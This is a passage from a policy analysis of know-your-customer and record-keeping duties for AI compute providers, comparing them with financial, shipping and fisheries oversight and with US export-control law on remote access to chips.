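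Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether these businesses ask for identification. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they emailed 3,773 providers in 182 countries a total of 7,466 times to ask for an anonymous company. They found the providers through web searches because many countries keep no register of them. Nearly half were in the United States. The consultants all gave ordinary reasons, such as limited liability, lower taxes and confidentiality.

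The researchers then randomly assigned different versions of the email to providers, as in a drug trial. The placebo email came from a low-risk customer. In other versions the customer worked in government procurement in a country with high corruption, or had a profile that suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, with or without the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra if the provider ignored the rules. Because of this random assignment, differences in the replies can be attributed to the emails and not to the kind of provider that received them.

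In 48% of the replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity document, so at most 52% met the standard. These percentages exclude emails that got no reply, but a determined customer can write to more providers. The study's "Dodgy Shopping Count" expresses this as the average number of providers that a given kind of customer would have to approach to get an untraceable company.

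Compared with the placebo group, providers were less likely to answer the customer with a corruption risk, but those who did answer were also less likely to demand certified documents. They were more careful with the apparent terrorist, who got fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company. Telling providers about the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. When they were offered more money, their demands for certified documents fell sharply. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) also lists this premium among the things that reduced compliance.

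This is unusually direct evidence that checkers ignore problems when a customer pays them to, but it has limits. An offer by email is not a completed sale, and some providers may have asked for documents later. The emails date from 2011 and 2012, and many countries have since tightened their rules. The study also tested businesses that sell companies, not banks, which are usually supervised more closely and have more to lose.

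Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found lower compliance in OECD countries than in developing ones, using data from 1,639 firms. Several countries that regulate corporate service providers had nearly perfect compliance. Countries choose whether to regulate, so this comparison is not experimental. But the findings suggest that supervision can work where reminding providers of the rules does not, and that a country's wealth is a poor guide to how well its companies check their customers.

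Banks often make the opposite mistake and refuse customers who have done nothing wrong. After several banks paid very large fines for weak controls, others closed the accounts of whole classes of customers, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told some 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, where many families live on remittances. De-risking may also have affected correspondent banks, which handle cross-border payments for other banks. According to the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Low profits explain part of the decline, so KYC rules can't account for all of it.

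Banks pay for KYC checks directly and recover much of the cost through their prices, but de-risking also harms the customers who lose their accounts. Some of them turn to cash couriers and informal networks, which are harder for the authorities to monitor. Liability strongly affects whether a checker is too lenient or too strict. An insurer with a safe harbour gains little by questioning a signed document. A bank may drop a small customer in a risky business because the account is worth little compared with a possible billion-dollar fine.

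### Containers chosen before loading

US customs officers used to examine foreign cargo mainly when it arrived, which would be too late if a container held a nuclear weapon. After the attacks of September 2001 they moved part of the work abroad. Shipping companies must declare the contents of US-bound containers 24 hours before loading, and importers must file further details about the seller, the buyer and the goods. A computer system scores each shipment for risk. Under the Container Security Initiative, which began in 2002, American officers at about 60 foreign ports review the high-risk shipments and ask local customs officers to examine them. The United States can also forbid a shipping company to load a container.

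US government figures from the 2010s suggest that customs officers examined only around 1% of US-bound containers before loading and took scanner images of about 5% in total, mostly on arrival. Nearly all containers also pass through radiation detectors in American ports. In 2007 Congress required scans of every US-bound container at foreign ports by 2012, but successive administrations have postponed the deadline. In trials, ports with little traffic managed to scan most of their US-bound containers, while large ports managed only a few per cent.

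Selecting containers for inspection only works if the declarations are informative. A shipping company mostly repeats what its customer has told it, as a marine insurer does with the price of oil. A customs officer, however, can open the container. Importers pay for filing and for delays, and the host country usually pays for its own scanners and staff. Its officers have some reason to hurry, because ports compete on speed and the possible target is in another country. But the port could lose American trade if its checks became unreliable.

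The system is hard to avoid because the goods have to enter the United States somewhere, and no shadow fleet of container ships has emerged to evade it. Smugglers still hide goods in ordinary shipments. It is also very hard to tell whether the system has prevented an attack, since such attacks were extremely rare before it existed.

### Ports that turn away fishing vessels

The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, applies the idea of port control to illegal fishing. Safety inspectors detain an unsafe ship so that its owner repairs it, but fisheries officers mainly want to keep the catch off the market. A foreign vessel must request entry in advance and declare its identity, fishing licences and catch. If the port state has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it must refuse entry or let the vessel in only for inspection and enforcement. It must also deny landing, refuelling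 and other services to a vessel found to have fished illegally. Ships in distress may still enter.

About 80 parties have joined the agreement, counting the EU as one. It is hard to evaluate because illegal catches go unrecorded, and because the governments that join and apply it well tend to improve their patrols and satellite monitoring too. Refusals are also as ambiguous a measure as ship detentions.

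The most encouraging evidence comes from an earlier regional scheme. From 2007, ports around the North-East Atlantic could let foreign vessels land frozen fish only after the flag state had confirmed that they had quota for it. Norwegian authorities estimated that vessels took more than 100,000 tonnes of Barents Sea cod above quota in 2005 and none in 2009. Given the size and timing of the fall, port control probably helped. But Norway and Russia also cooperated more closely on enforcement in those years, so the scheme does not explain the whole fall. It also covered a region where a few well-run states controlled nearly all the convenient ports.

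A fishing vessel can try to avoid inspection by finding a port in a country that has not joined or does not enforce the rules, or by transferring its catch at sea to a refrigerated cargo ship, which mixes it with fish from other vessels. Port states pay for the inspections, which is a considerable burden for poor countries. Landing and processing fish also brings a port money and jobs, which gives local officials a reason to be lenient.

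### Where compute differs

The shadow fleet could grow quickly because old tankers were for sale and Russian insurers could write replacement policies. A customer that loses access to a compute provider needs many working AI chips, which are much harder to replace than an insurance policy, so a parallel market in computing would probably grow more slowly. It could still draw on the many advanced chips already in countries with little interest in American or European rules, and on the chips Huawei makes.

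A compute provider would also know more than an insurer, because it can measure how customers use its machines. But like the insurers, it would have little to go on about safety tests except the customer's signature.

Fish and containers have to reach land, where an officer can inspect them, but a trained model can cross borders over a network. A container also stays mostly unchanged after an officer approves and seals it, while a customer renting machines can start a different computation the day after being approved.

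Compute contracts are also far larger than most of the business in these histories. A shell company sells for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, which leaves little money for checking the buyer carefully. A provider with a contract worth hundreds of millions can easily afford lawyers and investigators, but it may not want them to find a reason to refuse the customer. Nscale, for example, would have lost most of its 2025 income by refusing Spring.

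## Proposals for what compute providers would check, record and refuse

Governments gave insurers and banks the job of checking customers because those companies already dealt with them. The proposals for compute providers rest on the same reasoning, and on the claim that an authority can oversee computing hardware more easily than any other input to an AI model.

### Why start with the machines

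Sastry and colleagues argue that AI hardware is suited to oversight because it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. An authority can find large installations, set numerical limits and keep chips from anyone who breaks the rules. It needs help from only the few firms that dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Data, algorithms and finished models cannot be controlled this way, because anyone who obtains them can copy them at almost no cost.

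Governments could use this to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets computing power and for what purpose, and to enforce rules. The paper's possible measures include compulsory reports by cloud companies, an international register of AI chips, and a system that requires several parties to agree before a risky training run starts. Its authors disagree about which would be desirable, and some measures still need basic research.

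Controlling hardware is much less effective once training ends, because the trained model is as easy to copy as any other file. Serving it to millions of people takes many chips, but serving a small group takes far fewer. Refusing to provide compute therefore works best before or during training. The argument also depends on compute strongly affecting what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues have good evidence of this for general-purpose models, whose performance has improved predictably as developers used more compute.

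### A customer check borrowed from banking

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require KYC checks on the largest users of AI computing. At the time, US export controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over a network. They advised against simply banning Chinese customers from American clouds, arguing that a provider knows how much a customer is using and can end a rental at any moment, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip. They wanted to require a licence only for large rentals to companies on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, which is a much narrower restriction than the November 2026 rule.

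The checks would begin at a threshold measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested setting it initially at the amount developers had used for the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of projects. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly.

A provider would ask such a customer for proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, which under the US definition means anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. It would compare the answers with government registers, ask what the computing power is for, and find out whether the customer plans to sublet it. The provider would have to report the customer to the government for reasons including unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, and a request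 for far more computing power than the leading models need. It would record refusals as well as approvals.

Nobody knows a project's total compute until the customer has used it, so Egan and Heim propose warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches 100% without passing the checks would lose access. They expect this to be rare, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and go through a sales team, and because most customers will be far below or far above the threshold.

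A check of this kind at Glomfjord would probably have identified Spring's owner, if the Financial Times is right about ByteDance and Spring answered truthfully. But the plan was for American providers, and Nscale is British. Egan and Heim hoped that other countries would adopt matching rules, with the threat of withholding American chips as a fallback.

They also took a lesson about penalties from banking history. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce American banks' reporting duties, and the banks largely ignored them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty. This fits the shell-company experiment, in which merely mentioning penalties made no difference.

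### Four jobs for the provider

Heim and colleagues expanded this customer check into a plan for compute providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers declare and enforce the rules.

Security comes first in the paper's list because a stolen model escapes all later oversight. Providers already guard their buildings and networks, while customers are responsible for their own software and staff. According to the paper, good practice on both sides is enough to stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not government-backed hackers. The paper suggests that regulators set stricter standards for data centres capable of training the most advanced models.

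Record keeping requires little new work because providers already track usage for billing. If an AI system later causes harm, investigators could use these records to trace who trained it and where. Providers would often keep the information until an authority with legal power asked for it, but regulators could demand immediate reports for very large training runs.

Verification takes more effort. Suppose a customer declares that it will train several small models, which would exempt it from a rule on large ones. The provider would compare this declaration with how the customer uses its computers. If the two did not match, it would ask for an explanation, as a bank does about an odd transfer, and refer the case to the regulator if the explanation was poor. Heim and colleagues would use spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

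A provider could enforce the rules by slowing a customer's work, closing its account, or refusing it machines until it proves that it has notified the government of a large run. Providers can already do all of this, but they cannot currently block one model and leave the rest of the customer's work alone, because they would have to see what the customer is running.

The paper separates verification from enforcement because the grounds for cutting off a customer may come from the police or an intelligence agency, and because a breach that a provider discovers may deserve a milder response. It also makes sense to let a regulator decide, because a provider that has to punish its best customer has a motive to overlook breaches.

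Compute providers also need oversight, and Heim and colleagues suggest inspecting and possibly licensing them. A register of chip sales would let a regulator compare the chips a provider has bought with the clusters it has declared.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

The plan depends on distinguishing a customer's data from data about how the customer uses the machines. Heim and colleagues base the account below on privacy policies, other public information and interviews with providers.

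| Type of data | What it can show | Availability and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Providers collect it, but customers can falsify much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The largest amount of compute the customer could have used | Providers collect it for billing, and it is very hard to falsify |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether machines are working on one task, and probably what sort of task | Providers collect it to keep the cluster running; disguising it makes the work less efficient |
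| Activity of each chip and its memory | A closer estimate of the compute used | Some providers collect it; disguising it also makes the work less efficient |
| Code, training data and settings | Which model the customer trained, on what data and with what tests | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

A provider can sometimes infer a customer's purpose from the order alone. In 2024, a customer who ordered tens of thousands of AI chips with very fast links between them probably intended to train a large model. The layout of the network shows which machines could have worked together on the training run. During the run, a provider would expect the chips to be busy at a fairly constant level and to exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. It would take technical tests to establish how reliably software can recognise these signs.

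The identity row is among the least dependable in the table, and the most dependable row contains no information about identity. A provider can therefore be nearly certain that somebody used 2,304 chips for six months and still be wrong about who it was.

### Counting the FLOP of a training run

Billing data are enough for a first estimate of compute, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting:

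compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips have to wait for data.

Suppose a customer rents 758 H100s for a year, roughly the number at which the November rule's licence requirement begins. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at its peak in the number format commonly used for training. With a utilisation of 40%, and about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, the result is:

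758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just under 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Another 43 chips, or a utilisation of 43%, would take the customer over the threshold. A provider that knows only what it billed can be sure only of an upper limit, about 2.4 × 10²⁵ at 100% utilisation. To decide a close case, it needs measurements from the machines, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed.

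Even a perfect measurement of a customer's compute includes experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a development project uses two to four times the compute of the training run in total. In the example, the final model may therefore account for as little as 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The count is better for ruling out customers who could not have reached a threshold than for proving that a customer crossed it.

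Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The formula and peak speed used above give about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that many machines, so about 38,000 would be enough.

### Why one provider's records are not enough

If the customer rents 758 chips from each of two providers, each provider calculates 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has nothing to report, although the chips together supply 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same gap appears when a customer trains a model with one provider for some months and then continues with another. Banks call this problem structuring, which means splitting a payment to stay below the amount that triggers a report.

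Heim and colleagues want providers to record the speed of the machines available to a customer as well as the running total of computation it has used. A customer with enough chips to reach the threshold within a normal training period would then stand out even if it left before reaching it. Providers would also have to compare records. Competition law may restrict this, because rivals would be exchanging information about their customers, so Egan and Heim ask the US authorities for guidance on what the law allows. They mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

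The comparison works only if both lists identify the customer the same way. The nearest equivalent to a ship's IMO number would be a verified record of the beneficial owner.

Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen compute threshold would discourage developers from splitting a training run among providers to stay below it. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above what the current generation needs, a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers, and few providers have large enough clusters. Training across separate sites is also inefficient because the links between them are slow.

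This argument was reasonable in 2024 for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it offers little reassurance about a threshold of 10²⁵. Even if the 2,304 chips at Glomfjord were no faster than H100s, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over four months at 40% utilisation. A developer could therefore stay under that threshold with modest contracts at a few mid-sized providers.

### From training to use

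Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme. Heim and colleagues included it because the compute a customer uses for inference indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. The case for including inference has since become stronger, because developers have found that a model often does better if it works on a problem for longer or makes many attempts. Its abilities therefore now depend partly on the compute available after training.

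In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ FLOP in a model that uses more compute when answering. All the thresholds he surveys apply only to training, not inference.

Ansari catalogues twenty measures for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference. He judges that the basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. The ratings are his own, although a second person rated seven of the measures and gave five of them the same rating. He also finds that the technology is ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills. None of the twenty would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

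Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI are more doubtful about monitoring by cloud companies. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider a scheme in which a provider looks for unusual surges in inference, such as those from someone using AI to search software for weaknesses. They are unsure whether such work would stand out from legitimate use. Software could also scan requests for signs of misuse, but on rented bare-metal servers this might require advances in confidential computing, and they question whether monitoring on that scale would be lawful or commercially viable. They see more promise in combining signals, so that a surge in computing together with a warning about content could justify inspecting a few selected records. DeepMind's parent company sells cloud services, which may colour its view of the commercial obstacles, but the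 technical doubt is fair.

KYC checks also differ between training and inference. A training customer signs a large contract and stays for months. Providers have far more inference customers to identify, and these customers send enormous numbers of small requests, often from automated programs.

### Certifying countries

Providers and their customers can move to countries with lax rules, so some researchers have looked to the international agencies for shipping, aviation and banking as models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outline a body that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They compare it to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force.

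Jurisdictional certification, which Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a design of this type. An international body would certify countries based on how well they supervise AI development, and each government would supervise its own companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators in this way, and the International Maritime Organization audits flag states. Heim and colleagues discuss a sanction that could help enforce such a scheme, in which members would export advanced chips only to countries that meet the standard.

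Certifying countries has a diplomatic advantage because no foreign inspector needs to enter a data centre or see a company's secrets. But it has the same weakness as the flag lists, since a certificate describes a country's general supervision and not any particular training run. A country's formal commitment to standards can also mean little, as the shell-company experiment showed for those of the Financial Action Task Force.

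It is also unclear why enough countries would join. Heim and colleagues expect some governments to court AI companies with light regulation, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. Withholding chips would hurt American chipmakers, and would work only while the United States and its partners make the best ones. Ho and colleagues add that standards may lag behind such fast-changing technology.

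A more drastic plan would use the same tools to stop large training runs altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that combines KYC checks and a global register with limits on chip production and caps on computation built into the hardware. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, and the paper advocates that goal. It acknowledges that the hardware measures in particular are not all ready for use. A ban would also require far more accurate measurement than a reporting duty, because overestimating a customer's compute could stop a project rather than just produce an unnecessary report.

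### Objections in principle

Privacy is the most common objection. Identity checks collect owners' home addresses and dates of birth, and usage records can reveal when a company is training a new model and how large the model is. A provider that also develops its own models, such as Google, would collect this information about its competitors. Governments might also misuse it. Heim and colleagues cite a Chinese law that obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and American orders that required Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts.

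Defenders of the plan reply that it concerns a small number of corporations, whose data has less legal protection than that of individuals, and that providers would use information they mostly hold already. A provider could avoid conflict with European privacy law by reporting to the government of the customer's country, which would then share some of the information with the US government. This answer is fairly good for large training runs but much weaker for inference, where the records may concern what millions of people ask a model.

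The main warning about cost also comes from banking. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial companies worldwide spent $274 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expect a far smaller burden for AI, because only a few wealthy customers would reach the threshold. Thorough checks on a customer who is about to spend $50 million cost little compared with the sale. Lost business may cost more than the checks, if customers prefer countries that require fewer of them.

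Oversight could also give a few organisations too much power. Rules favour large companies with lawyers, and a small developer that loses its provider may not find another. Under a chip-based club, the United States could decide which countries may build advanced AI at all. To limit this risk, Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing, use such controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, review them periodically and attach procedural protections. Heim and colleagues want an appeals process, but an appeal helps a developer only if it is quick, since its training run is halted while it waits. Neither set of safeguards does much to limit one state's power over others.

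The deepest objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Ansari reports researcher Sara Hooker's argument that the relation between training compute and risk is neither stable nor consistent. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 801 H100s a year to reach today would take about 80 of them a year to reach two years from now.

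Supporters mostly concede the point and defend thresholds as a first filter for deciding where an authority should look more closely. Egan and Heim would leave small dangerous models to other safeguards. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests of a model's abilities cannot reveal unknown dangers. They would keep a compute limit but lower it whenever developers achieve the same performance with less compute.

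Lowering the threshold, however, weakens the answers to the other objections. A threshold that drops tenfold every two years soon applies to universities and small companies, for whom the checks are expensive and the loss of privacy is harder to justify. If the threshold stays high, the scheme remains cheap and unobtrusive but misses a growing number of capable models. The proposals call for regular review of the threshold, but this does not remove the trade-off.

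### Inspecting developers directly

A regulator could instead oversee the companies that build the models, which Goemans and colleagues call entity governance. It would examine a developer's internal rules, safety committees and channels for reporting problems, and could require the developer to register or obtain authorisation. It could also require an extra review before the developer lets a model reason for much longer than before, a change that would not affect any count of training compute.

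Embedded evaluators, a more intrusive version, are outside specialists who work inside a developer with access to its models and staff. They could read the results of a safety test and ask why the company released a model anyway, which no compute provider can do. They are also less hindered when a developer owns its data centre. In that case, even Heim and colleagues rely instead on whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator.

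Evaluators depend on the developer for access, and those who work alongside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. Nobody can send evaluators to a developer they don't know exists, and Goemans and colleagues note that supervising organisations does little to control open-weight models and scattered development. Licences may favour established companies, and internal safety rules can become a paperwork exercise.

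Compute disclosures, which Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026, would be less demanding for a developer than a resident evaluator. A disclosure is still a statement by an interested party, like the attestations on Russian oil. Unlike a marine insurer, a provider can check the statement against its own bills, which show roughly how much compute a customer could have used. A developer that reported 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after renting enough machines for 5 × 10²⁵ would need to explain the difference.

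The two approaches can therefore complement each other. Provider records can reveal a large developer that has not come forward and show that a disclosure is implausible, but they cannot replace an evaluator who reads the safety tests. This combination works least well for companies that own their machines, because the same company then supplies both the billing records and the disclosures.

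## What current law lets governments demand, and where its reach ends

A government that wants a provider's records, or wants to place evaluators inside a developer, needs legal authority over the territory where the machines stand, the company that runs them, or the goods themselves. Hardly any law in force requires a compute provider to find out what its customers train. The American rule of November 2026, which reaches furthest, is based on authority over goods and mostly concerns who the customer is.

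### Territory, company and goods

The Glomfjord data centre stands in Norway, which makes Norway its host state. Norway could require the operator to admit inspectors, name its customers and keep usage records, and its police could enforce this. Since 2025 Norway has required data centre operators to register with its communications authority and meet security standards, but the register mainly shows who runs a building. Norway's power ends when the computing work moves abroad, and a customer can copy its model to another country without moving any machines.

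Nscale is based in Britain. British courts can order the company to produce its records, including those about machines abroad, because its directors and accounts are within their jurisdiction. But a customer who dislikes British rules can rent from a provider based elsewhere.

American authority over goods has the widest reach. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law covers the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if they never enter the United States, because American technology went into making them. A chip stays under US law even after someone builds it into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review (2026). People who never dealt with an American company can therefore break American law. According to Mondaq (2026), a colocation landlord may be liable for restricted chips that a tenant, or the tenant's customer, uses on the landlord's premises. Civil penalties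 can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and deliberate offenders risk up to 20 years in prison.

A state may sometimes regulate what people do in another country, but its officers may not act there without that country's permission. US export officials therefore need the host government's cooperation for an end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that the location and use of exported goods match what the buyer declared.

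| Ground | Who holds it at Glomfjord | What it allows | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Norway | Entering the building, seizing machines, requiring records | The customer's work can move abroad |
| Company | Britain, over Nscale | Ordering the company to produce records from any of its sites | No right of entry abroad; customers can choose a foreign provider |
| Goods | United States, over the chips | Forbidding sales and uses worldwide, and punishing violations | No right of entry abroad; buyers must need American technology |

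### Earlier American attempts

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. The rule would have required them to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, make foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A British provider such as Nscale would have been outside the rule unless it resold American services.

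The department had not finished this rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of its two legal bases, in January 2025. The revocation left the other basis, a 2021 order on cyberattacks, in place, so the proposal could in principle return. There is good indirect evidence that no such duty is in force. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The bill would add little if they already had to report it.

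Executive Order 14110 also required developers to report if they trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). Anyone with a computing cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total power. No publicly known cluster was that large at the time, so the cluster requirement was meant for those that companies were about to build.

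California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which used the same threshold for clusters. The operator of such a cluster would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, record how the customer paid, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the machines the customer was using for its models. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill covered domestic customers, so it came close to what Egan and Heim had suggested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law about the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, puts duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

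BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, relied on power over goods. It set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with easier terms for some countries than for others, and added a control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. It also built on BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* from the previous autumn, which let data centre operators apply for advance approval to buy chips without a separate licence for each order.

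In its guidance for applicants, BIS acknowledged that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own its computers, manage the logins and use the computing power. It told the owner of the computers to apply. The scheme was the closest American law has come to certifying compute providers, and the November rule abolished it.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This left it unclear which older restrictions still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they receive them (Wise, 2026). By then the uncertainty had lasted about a year, and one unnamed industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap (Quartz, 2026).

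One American rule does require someone to examine the chips. In January 2026 BIS opened a route for selling certain less advanced chips to China, and Pillsbury explains that an independent laboratory in the United States must first test a sample from each batch. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also requires the Chinese buyer to run know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network. Laboratory tests can confirm what a chip is capable of but not what the buyer will do with it, so oversight of its use again depends on a company checking its own customers.

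### How the November rule works

The rule's core provision, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that give covered companies more than 12 million units of TPP. Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable.

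TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The limit therefore corresponds to 758 H100s. It corresponds to 334 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each, according to National Law Review (2026). The 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord have a total TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have 36,000 chips. If they perform like B200s, their total TPP would be about 108 times the limit.

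The new limit is much lower than the allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, which let most buyers each receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, but it applies only to computing power for covered companies.

TPP also measures speed, while thresholds such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP count total computation. (Bernabei and colleagues mistakenly describe the EU threshold as operations per second.) A covered company with 750 H100s stays below the American limit however long it uses them, but at 40% utilisation it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months. The limit is suited to denying a rival large clusters, but it is a poor way to find out who trains large models.

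BIS adds up covered companies' access at one data centre or across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked, physically or digitally, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot get under the limit by dividing one pool of machines between two buildings. But BIS does not combine what one company rents from unconnected providers, so this is a weaker safeguard than the exchange of records that Heim and colleagues wanted.

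The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a covered company above the limit, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. According to WilmerHale, the requirement binds anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about it.

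Suppliers must ask who owns a data centre's customers and be able to show BIS what checks the data centre ran. If the answers are insufficient and the supplier ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use. This is stricter than the price cap on Russian oil, under which an insurer mostly needed the right paperwork on file. Still, a supplier that receives complete and plausible records has little reason to investigate further.

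One part of the rule depends on what the customer does. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the rule covers access for a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a covered company or supplies models to one. A data centre that rents machines to a Singaporean AI developer may therefore need to know who the developer's clients are. The provider can ask, but it has few ways to check the answer, because billing and usage data don't show who will receive the model.

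Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the limit have 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The threatened penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing ban such a licence would lift. The threat is serious for a provider that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so for one that already has all the machines it wants.

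The exception for recommender systems applies only if the data centre provides the computing power exclusively for such systems and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that also generates text, images or video does not qualify. If ByteDance used most of its chips at Glomfjord to choose TikTok videos and a few to train a chatbot, the whole arrangement would probably lose the exception. Nscale rents out bare machines, so it would struggle to show that ByteDance was not doing this.

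A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their intended use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to forbidden users. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the parties, products, quantities and dates. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that BIS will watch for foreign governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. The United States is thus using its control over chip exports to influence how other governments use their powers within their own borders.

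The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay there are not exported. Section 744.24 would not cover a ByteDance subsidiary that rented 2,304 chips in Virginia. American officials could obtain records or a search warrant more easily in Virginia than in Norway, but no similar federal rule would require the provider to identify the subsidiary's owner beforehand.

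### The dispute over statutory authority

BIS may have exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that computing services are not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November, as Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reports. The bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

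BIS can reasonably argue that it is still regulating goods rather than the service. Section 744.24 regulates the supply of chips according to their intended use, as export law has long done for goods that might end up in weapons programmes. US export regulations also define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end user or end use, so a transfer can occur without the item moving.

This defence is strong for new shipments but weaker for the 90-day deadline, because the deadline covers chips that are already installed and may have served the same customer for years with no change in use.

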